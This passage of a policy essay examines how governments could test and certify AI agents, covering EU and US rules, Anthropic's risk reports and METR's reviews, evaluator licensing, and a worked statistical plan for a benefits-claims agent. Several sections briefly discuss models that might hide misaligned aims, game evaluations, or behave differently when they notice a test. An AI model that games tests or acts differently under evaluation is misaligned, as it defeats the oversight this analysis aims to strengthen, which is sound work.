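| When the rules apply | Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply | From 2 December 2027, after lawmakers agreed to postpone the original date of 2 August 2026 |

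Neither set of rules contains a pass mark. An American agency decides what result is good enough. A European provider must set its thresholds before testing, which stops it from lowering them after a bad result, but it can choose low ones. For benefits systems, the Act also lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment (the formal check that a product meets the law) without an outside body. In both the United States and Europe, the party that wants to use or sell the system is therefore its main examiner.

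Under M-25-21, an agency that can't inspect a vendor's model may query the system and study its answers, or give the vendor a set of test cases and receive the results. The first method is sound, but the second lets the vendor administer its own exam. The agency would have to trust that the vendor ran the agent it is selling, ran it only once, and adjusted nothing.

Both systems allow something like the Pendleton Act's exempt posts. An American agency can run a small pilot without meeting all the requirements, and it can argue that an AI system's output isn't the "principal basis" for a decision because an official clicks "approve". The EU exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment, although a system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. Some exemptions make sense, since software that sorts post doesn't need an impact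 assessment. But the provider or agency is usually the first to judge whether its own system is exempt.

New York City held its MyCity chatbot, which it put online in October 2023, to a looser standard than even these rules set. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, asked it the sort of questions a business owner would ask. Besides giving the wrong advice about workers' tips, it said landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, which is illegal in New York.

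A proper test would have been cheap, because the city's own departments knew the answers. If a chatbot gets 10 percent of questions wrong, the chance that 50 randomly chosen questions reveal at least one error is:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

A few officials could have written and marked 50 questions in a day or two. A general score for the underlying model would not have replaced this work, since MyCity had to get New York's rules right.

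### Why an office can't buy the test off the shelf

An agency that wants to test a benefits agent will probably look for an existing benchmark. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers and found no benchmark that met all their criteria for public-sector work. Their detailed figures show what the existing benchmarks lack.

Cost and fairness are the measures reported least often. About 21 percent of the papers report what an agent costs to run, 1.9 percent report any measure of fairness, and one paper reports both. Cost matters because agents that solve the same task can differ in price by a factor of ten or more, and an office that tests an expensive version may later be tempted to buy a cheaper one. Fairness is harder to define because it may mean equal error rates for all groups in one setting and a minimum standard for every group in another. Rystrøm and colleagues checked only whether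 a benchmark reports some measure of fairness, not whether that measure is the right one.

Few of the tests resemble the work of a government office either. Only eight benchmarks both link tasks into a process and cover work specific to the public sector, and they concern courts, climate finance, logistics and security. A benefits office could still learn something from a court benchmark, since judges also apply rules to disputed facts, but the benchmark would not show whether an agent notices that a claimant's second payslip is missing.

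Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and checked its judgements against their own on a sample of 54. The model classified far too many benchmarks as testing a linked process, 27 percent compared with the researchers' 9 percent, which strengthens their negative finding. But it classified fewer benchmarks as concerning the public sector than the researchers did, 15 percent compared with 24 percent, so it may have missed some relevant tests. The overall conclusion probably still holds, because a benchmark must report both cost and fairness to meet every criterion, and only one paper does.

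The review also leaves out robustness, which is whether small changes to a case alter the decision. The researchers considered it important but found too many competing definitions to score it. A benefits office badly needs robustness, since a claimant should not lose money for writing "spouse" instead of "wife".

They advise public bodies not to draw conclusions from a benchmark score about anything the benchmark doesn't measure. If a test doesn't measure fairness, the office using it should assume it knows nothing about the agent's fairness, however high the score. Most offices therefore need to write at least part of the test themselves or rely on someone else who has examined the agent.

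### Developers as examiners

The examiner is usually the developer. AI companies test their own models, decide what to publish and control which outsiders can look inside the models. The examiner is therefore captured from the start, without anyone having to corrupt an independent one.

Anthropic publishes more about its own testing than the law requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models probably can't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from any that existed.

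Publishing the argument is useful because it lets other people challenge it. But the company both set the standards and judged whether its models met them. Since its previous report, it had changed two of its thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons. There may have been good reasons for the changes, but human exam candidates rarely get to revise the standard between sittings. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which might be useful but shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

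Outsiders also depend on the company to tell them about its failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) draws on the same report, in which Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered conversations with contractors for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, because a less candid company could have kept quiet and a government customer would probably not have found out.

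### What METR found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Part of the evidence came from a survey, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

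METR also reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

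The reason for their agreement matters as much as the agreement itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 2 percent chance that it is able to act on them, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of serious harm is:

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.001

If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being able to act on such aims and nothing else changes, the result is 0.025, which is 25 times as high. A favourable finding that rests on weak abilities no longer holds when those abilities improve, so an agency that read only the word "low" and then installed a newer model might be relying on an outdated finding.

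Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and they say they did not change their conclusions. On 15 October, five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced better terms for future work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it has begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. The company can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

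METR published the results of a much deeper inspection on 5 November.

| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Harm from misaligned models | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| Evidence | The internal risk report | The private report and extensive other unpublished data |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

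According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that it had removed material at the company's request and whether its findings depended on that material. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the second review harder for the public to check than the first, even though the evaluators saw more. Readers could in principle compare the first review with Anthropic's published report, whereas for the second they have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

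METR still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How independent is an invited guest?

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Critics think this leaves out the most important ties. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from the work, because under those rules an accountant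 who has lived with or dated the people under audit has a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

Embedded evaluators have less power than the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the two. A bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor can order it to change its conduct, whereas an evaluator such as METR can only publish what it finds.

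Gyges is less convincing about what these ties have done so far. In its reviews, METR has found a conclusion badly supported, called a report far from adequate and suggested that Anthropic missed its own warning sign. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to write this. But METR can keep its role only as long as Anthropic tolerates such findings. Song examiners, by contrast, could mark down a minister's nephew because the minister did not control their access to the examination compound.

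Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Commercial evaluators face an additional pressure, because a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator may not rehire it after a harsh report. A developer with several options could gradually favour the more lenient evaluators without asking any of them to change a report. An agency or a public fund could remove this pressure by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers.

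### Should evaluators need a licence?

American law does not specify who may call themselves an AI evaluator. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but each company still chooses its own. In October 2026, a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the rival Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would override so many state laws, Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than no law at all.

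Licensing evaluators would give them authority that doesn't depend on the developer's invitation. The licensing body could set rules on shares, gifts and personal ties, require evaluators to publish unfavourable results, and bar those who hid them. It could also give licensed evaluators a legal right of access. A government office with no AI specialists would benefit most, because it can't otherwise tell a careful evaluator from a company that sells reassuring certificates. India's experience is a warning, because a blacklisted testing company there went on to run another examination.

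Opponents of licensing can point out that a licence implies an agreed body of knowledge, which doesn't yet exist for the gravest risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Even when a model behaves well on the usual tests, it is hard to tell whether its training taught it to game them. A licence granted too early could fix today's weak methods in law and make them look reliable. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that many researchers can dispute it and standards can develop.

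Licensing also limits the supply of examiners, who are already scarce. Established evaluators could protect their trade, as medieval guilds did, by helping to write rules that newcomers can't meet. The industry or politicians could also gain control of the licensing body. A government that applies political tests to AI models might refuse licences to evaluators who reported inconvenient results.

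Cotra's objection is strong for the risks it concerns, such as a model that hides its aims, but much weaker for an agent that decides benefit claims. Experienced officials can work out the right decision on most claims and count the agent's errors, so other people could check an evaluator's report. Licensing could therefore begin with such routine work and leave evaluations of catastrophic risk to the more open process that Cotra wants.

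The licensing body would need a way to judge evaluators, and a list of qualifications would be a weak one. It could instead give each applicant an agent with ten planted faults, for example one that ignores a recent change in the income limit, and require the applicant to find at least nine. If each fault is an independent chance, an evaluator who usually finds 95 percent of faults would pass about 91 percent of the time. One who finds half of them would pass about 1 percent of the time:

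(10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 0.011

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. An exercise in which evaluators look for faults planted by a licensing body would need new faults each time, or training companies would soon sell lists of them. It would also show only whether evaluators can find the kinds of fault that the licensing body knows how to plant.

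## A worked example: certifying an AI agent to decide benefit claims

The agency in this example and all its figures are invented. It pays housing and disability benefits and receives a million claims a year. Its 300 officials spend about half an hour on each claim, or 500,000 hours in total. A vendor offers an AI agent that would read each file, decide the claim and write to the claimant.

### How an AI candidate differs from a person

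An official who misunderstands the rule on lodgers makes mistakes only in the claims she decides, about 3,300 a year. An agent with the same misunderstanding gets every claim with a lodger wrong, because all its copies share that misunderstanding. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, describes the general concern that when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated.

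Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that the common objections to using one algorithm for every decision fail, and that others have some force but aren't decisive. The agency has one reason to agree, since a single correction would fix every copy of the agent, whereas retraining 300 officials takes months. But somebody has to notice the error first. When officials read a rule differently, they treat similar claims differently, and eventually a claimant or supervisor asks why. Copies that share a misunderstanding give the same wrong answer, so there is no inconsistency to prompt the question.

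A second AI model would be a weaker check than it seems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 items that one AI judge had gotten wrong with high confidence. The models repeated the judge's mistake in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

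An agent can change after it passes. In January 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving each one. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that some months later the company's co-chief executive said it could "tune the system" to approve more of them. Retuning a certified model is more like giving its certificate to a new candidate than like a doctor becoming less cautious after passing the medical examinations.

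Punishment also works differently for an AI agent. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Patients can still sue and the state can end the agreement, but every penalty falls on the company. A doctor may check a dose twice because she fears losing her licence, a threat that doesn't exist for software. The agency therefore has to give the vendor a reason to prevent errors, for instance by cutting its payment for each one that an audit finds.

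Finally, a high exam score is weaker evidence of an AI candidate's other abilities than of a person's. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on Poland's examination for members of its National Appeal Chamber, which hears procurement disputes. GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4 percent of the knowledge questions correctly when it could look up legal texts, but the models' written legal work averaged under 40 percent for substance. Today's models would probably write better rulings. Even so, the agency can't infer good decisions from an AI agent's good answers about benefits law, though it might from a law graduate's.

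### The nine steps

Besides Utah's pilot, the closest precedent is Smart Check, a statistical model that Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows it from its design in 2019 to its cancellation in 2023. Smart Check weighed 15 facts about an applicant and was much simpler than an agent. But the city tested it on old cases and then on live ones, which few governments have done.

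| Step | Supporting case | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the power | Growth of exempt posts after the Pendleton Act | Measured in people, analogy for AI |
| 2. Use unpublished claims newer than the training data | Chatbot Arena, where practice on similar questions doubled a model's win rate | Measured in AI |
| 3. Mix the agent's decisions with officials' and mark them blind | Song China and Brazil | Measured in people, analogy for AI |
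| 4. Repeat and vary the claims | Google's test of easy questions | Measured in AI |
| 5. Count errors by group | Smart Check | Measured in software, in one city |
| 6. Fix the version | Meta's special version of Llama 4 | Measured in AI, in one case |
| 7. Run the agent beside officials, without effect | Smart Check | Measured in software, in one city |
| 8. Grant limited authority in stages | British India's probation and Utah's pilot | Analogy |
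| 9. Audit, retest and revoke | China's examinations, which changed too little as the work changed | Analogy |

The evidence for staged authority is weaker than its popularity suggests. Robertson's figures for British India combine the effects of selection and probation, and Utah's pilot is still in its first stage.

### Writing the test

The agency begins by stating the power it might give the agent. Utah's agreement, for example, lists about 190 drugs for which the system may renew existing prescriptions. The system can't prescribe anything new or handle controlled substances, and it must pass cases outside the guidelines to a doctor. The agency could similarly let the agent grant claims from tenants with regular wages, and have it refer everything else to an official, including any claim it would refuse. The power to refuse should come later, because a wrong refusal can leave somebody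 unable to pay the rent, whereas a wrong grant costs public money.

The agency has to settle the referral rule before the test. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how to qualify AI agents for use, chose its cut-offs on one set of clinical cases and froze them before trying the agents on 375 others. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds that an error rate has to be calculated from the answers the system would release. So if the agent refers 40 percent of claims, the agency must sample 5,000 claims to get 3,000 that the agent would decide alone.

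*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76 percent of some 7,000 AI checks needed no human attention. An agency can't infer from this that the agent could handle 76 percent of claims alone, because the checks came from only 200 applications, about 35 each. If problems occurred independently across checks, almost no application would get through all 35 without one. Real problems cluster in difficult files, so the true share of applications without problems is higher than that.

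The agency draws its test claims at random from the months after the model's training data ends, and keeps them secret, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends. It keeps each claim's original file, even when scans are blurred or pages are missing.

### Marking it

An official decides each test claim in the ordinary way, and the agent decides it too. Clerks put both decisions into one standard form, and two experienced officials mark them blind. A decision counts as wrong if no competent official could lawfully have made it.

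Markers will disagree about some claims. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in health care, two people judged an agent's attempts at 60 tasks and disagreed on four. At that rate, 3,000 claims would produce 200 disputes. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), examiners' strictness alone changed about one result in 25 in a British clinical examination for doctors. An agency trying to measure an error rate near one in 1,000 would be unable to tell those errors from the markers' own mistakes, so a third official has to settle each dispute before anyone learns who made the decision.

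Rechecking a few marks is not enough. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a second AI model agreed with all 40 marks it rechecked, but that this result is compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 7 percent. Evidence on AI markers is mixed. People agreed with the AI judge in "HealthAdminBench" as often as they agreed with each other, but AI marks for the Polish examination differed substantially from the human committee's. The agency could let an AI marker check whether a letter states the deadline for an appeal, and have people mark the decision.

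Next, the agency runs each claim several times and changes details that shouldn't matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time, because varying steps make its work harder to audit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) advises setting minimum results before the runs and reporting each measure separately.

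### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Suppose the agent makes no wrong decision in *n* claims. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the same formula for patients in medical trials:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

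The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For 3,000 claims the bound is 0.001, or 0.1 percent. In a year with a million claims, that is:

0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 wrong decisions

An agency that announced "no errors in 3,000 cases" would still have to tell the public that up to 1,000 people a year might get a wrong decision. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 1,000.

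If the agent makes a few errors, the agency needs a larger test to support the same limit of 0.1 percent.

| Wrong decisions in the test | Claims needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same growth in test size for a looser standard. Establishing with 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The agency has to choose in advance how many claims to test and how many errors to allow. If it planned on 3,000 claims and extended the test to 4,700 after a single error, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent would have nearly an 8 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

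A larger test is also fairer to the vendor. An agent that gets only one claim in 10,000 wrong would have a 74 percent chance of deciding 3,000 claims without an error, so an agency that allowed no errors would reject it about one time in four. If the rule allowed two errors in 6,300 claims, the same agent would pass 97 percent of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, approaches the problem by asking how far a clean result should change somebody's mind. Suppose the agency thinks that error rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent are equally likely. After 3,000 clean claims, the odds of the higher rate fall to:

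(0.999 ÷ 0.9995)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.22

The higher rate still has an 18 percent chance of being true. Kaur's analysis is more encouraging about common errors, since 299 cases without an error are enough to put the upper bound on the error rate at 1 percent. An agency can therefore rule out an error-prone agent with a few hundred cases, but it needs many more to distinguish a good agent from a very good one.

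### Errors by group

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the same rule applies to subgroups. If 5 percent of claimants have a disability that affects their speech, about 150 of the 3,000 test claims will be theirs. If the agent makes no errors on those 150, the upper bound on its error rate for the group is 2 percent. The group makes 50,000 claims a year, so the test can't rule out 1,000 wrong decisions a year in this group. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent for each of five groups, the agency would need 15,000 test claims, 3,000 from each group.

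Amsterdam's first version of Smart Check was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed. In its public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam stated that, on almost all sensitive characteristics, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did. But in the live pilot, the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women.

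The city had also measured its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag the same two groups. Amsterdam abandoned the model and went back to relying on the caseworkers. That may have been the right decision, because the model was no better at finding the applications that needed scrutiny. But the test should also cover officials' decisions, because an agency that measures only the AI agent can't tell whether rejecting it protects anyone.

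### Two assumptions behind the number

The figure of 1,000 depends on the test claims resembling live ones and on the agent behaving the same way on both. Kaur treats resemblance as a requirement separate from sample size, because a larger sample of the wrong cases doesn't help. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* includes a similar check on how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reporting none. If the agency's markers never phone claimants to check the facts in their files, they will miss errors caused by false documents.

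The calculation fails completely if the agent notices the test and behaves differently. Kaur points out that when a model adopts one strategy for everything it takes to be a test, all its answers depend on that one choice. We might then learn little more from the 3,000 results than from a single one. Repeating claims creates a milder version of this problem. Running 100 claims 30 times each shows how much the agent's decisions vary on the same claim, but it still covers only 100 claims.

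### How test cases go out of date

Even a test that resembles live claims today may not resemble them in a year, because claimants use AI too. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) searched 12 countries for services where AI seemed to have increased the number or complexity of requests. They began with 2,288 candidates and kept 84 cases in 11 countries. In each, an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change.

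In 87 percent of the cases, people used language models to write legally sophisticated text cheaply and handled the rest themselves. Nine cases concerned benefits and social protection. In Brazil, people tried to get a disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates. Some German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025, and they received some letters of more than 4,000 pages.

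The study doesn't establish how common such surges are or that AI caused them. Some surges began before ChatGPT appeared, only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and the collection omits cases that nobody noticed. The certifier needs only a weaker finding, that the contents of submissions are changing, and 90 percent of the cases involved more complex requests.

To see the effect on a certificate, suppose the agent gets 0.05 percent of ordinary claims wrong and 1 percent of claims with long AI-written statements. When the agency tests it, a tenth of claims are of the long kind:

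0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 percent

Two years later half of them are:

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525 percent

Wrong decisions rise from 1,450 a year to 5,250, although the agent has not changed. The old test would not reveal this, because the agent would score as well on it as before. The agency should test the agent on newly drawn claims every few months, and sooner if simple features of the claims, such as the length of statements, change.

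Using identical copies of the agent makes fraud more attractive. A forged certificate that fools one official may not fool the next, but one that fools the agent will probably work again, so a dishonest claims company could submit it thousands of times. A test drawn from past claims wouldn't contain this forgery. The agency could pay a few people to try to cheat the agent. An outside team found weaknesses in Doctronic's system this way, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

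### From a trial without effect to limited authority

The certificate should name the exact version of the model, along with its instructions, tools and referral rule. By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) includes a plan in which Doctronic promises "continuous improvement" and the use of clinical outcomes in training. This may improve the system, but it makes earlier results weaker evidence about the version in use. A vendor will fairly object that fixing a security flaw can't wait for a new examination. The agency could let an urgent fix run for a month after 500 clean claims, which put the bound at 0.6 percent, while it prepares a full retest.

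The agent then works beside officials on live claims. Only the officials' decisions count, and they don't see the agent's. Internal tests had found Smart Check 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, but in a live trial on nearly 1,600 applications, it flagged more people than they did and was no better at choosing whom to flag. The invented agency's trial would be safer than that one, because Smart Check's scores could help send an applicant to investigators.

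Officials have to examine some of the agreements as well as the disagreements. In Utah, doctors agreed with 91 percent of the system's recommendations to renew. When a doctor didn't approve one, a second doctor reviewed it, and in 97 percent of cases at least one doctor supported the system. Nobody reviewed the renewals that the first doctor had approved, so the second review could only raise the system's score. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

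Utah's plan for increasing the system's authority has three phases. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Even with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2 percent after 250 cases and 0.24 percent after 1,250. The plan lists rates to measure, such as agreement with doctors, but its review procedure sets no minimum for any of them. The agency would need longer phases, with a limit on errors in each.

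| Stage | What the agent may do | What officials do | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without effect | Nothing that reaches a claimant | Decide every claim | 10,000 claims |
| Approval first | Grant routine claims | Approve each grant before payment | 3,000 claims |
| Review afterwards | Grant routine claims | Review each grant within a week | 6,300 claims |
| Audit | Grant routine claims, and refuse them under fixed rules | Audit a random 200 decisions a week, and approve each refusal for the first year | Until the certificate lapses |

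### Auditing and revoking

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a weekly audit of 200 decisions would find two or more errors about once a year by chance. If the rate rose to 1 percent, 59 percent of audits would find that many. The agency could therefore suspend the agent whenever an audit finds two or more errors. This rule would cause roughly one false alarm a year and have a 93 percent chance of catching the tenfold rise within three weeks. At full volume the agent would make about 580 wrong decisions in that time, so the agency would also need to reopen recent claims of the same kind.

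Utah or Doctronic may end their agreement at any time and for any reason. The agency would find it harder to stop using its agent, which would be deciding up to 19,000 claims a week. Officials would need 9,600 hours to do that work, nearly the whole working time of the original staff. The agency should keep the last certified version ready to run, and enough officials to handle urgent claims if that version has the same fault as the one it replaces.

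People who will have to deal with the agent's mistakes should know about the agent in advance. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah had pilots with three more companies by October. In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients and advocates opposed Smart Check from the start, and its objections led the city to drop age and other variables that could have caused bias.

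### The cost, and the case for spending it on audits

Suppose that one official and two markers each spend half an hour on each of 3,000 test claims, and that 200 disputes take two hours apiece. The test then takes 4,900 hours, or about 1 percent of the time officials now spend deciding claims. Testing five groups properly would take about 5 percent of that time. Audits add 5,200 hours a year. Amsterdam put the cost of Smart Check at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, and got no usable system. But a failed system can do far more damage than a failed trial. In the Dutch child benefits scandal, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud.

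A critic could accept these sums and still say that the agency should spend the money on audits and appeals. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) give this view some support in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. They interviewed six German officials and found that oversight units get involved when a project starts or changes, but seldom monitor it after approval. Agents act too often, and across too many departments, for occasional approvals to control them. Six interviews in one country are thin evidence, but the flooding study also supports the critic's view, because an entry test can't cover claims that nobody has thought of making yet.

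The agency should audit the agent's decisions, not use the number of appeals to estimate how often the agent is wrong. If one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, 1,000 wrong refusals produce 100 appeals, and hardly anyone appeals against being paid too much. Claimants still need appeals to get money they were wrongly refused, but a right of appeal does little to reassure them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, an account of research on benefit recipients, reports that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly.

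The critic is right about audits in the long run. At 200 decisions a week, the agency would audit more than 3,000 live decisions within four months, and those would be better evidence than the entry test because they are real and recent. The entry test matters most at the beginning. An agent that gets 5 percent of claims wrong would harm about 960 people in its first week at full volume, and a few hundred test claims would almost certainly have revealed that error rate.

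The critic can reply that the approval stage protects those people without any test, since an official signs every grant. That protection fails if automation bias leads officials to approve the agent's mistakes. If money were tight, the agency would do better to shorten the entry test to 300 claims, enough to exclude an agent with an error rate above 1 percent, than to cut the audits. It would then have to keep the agent in the supervised stages longer.
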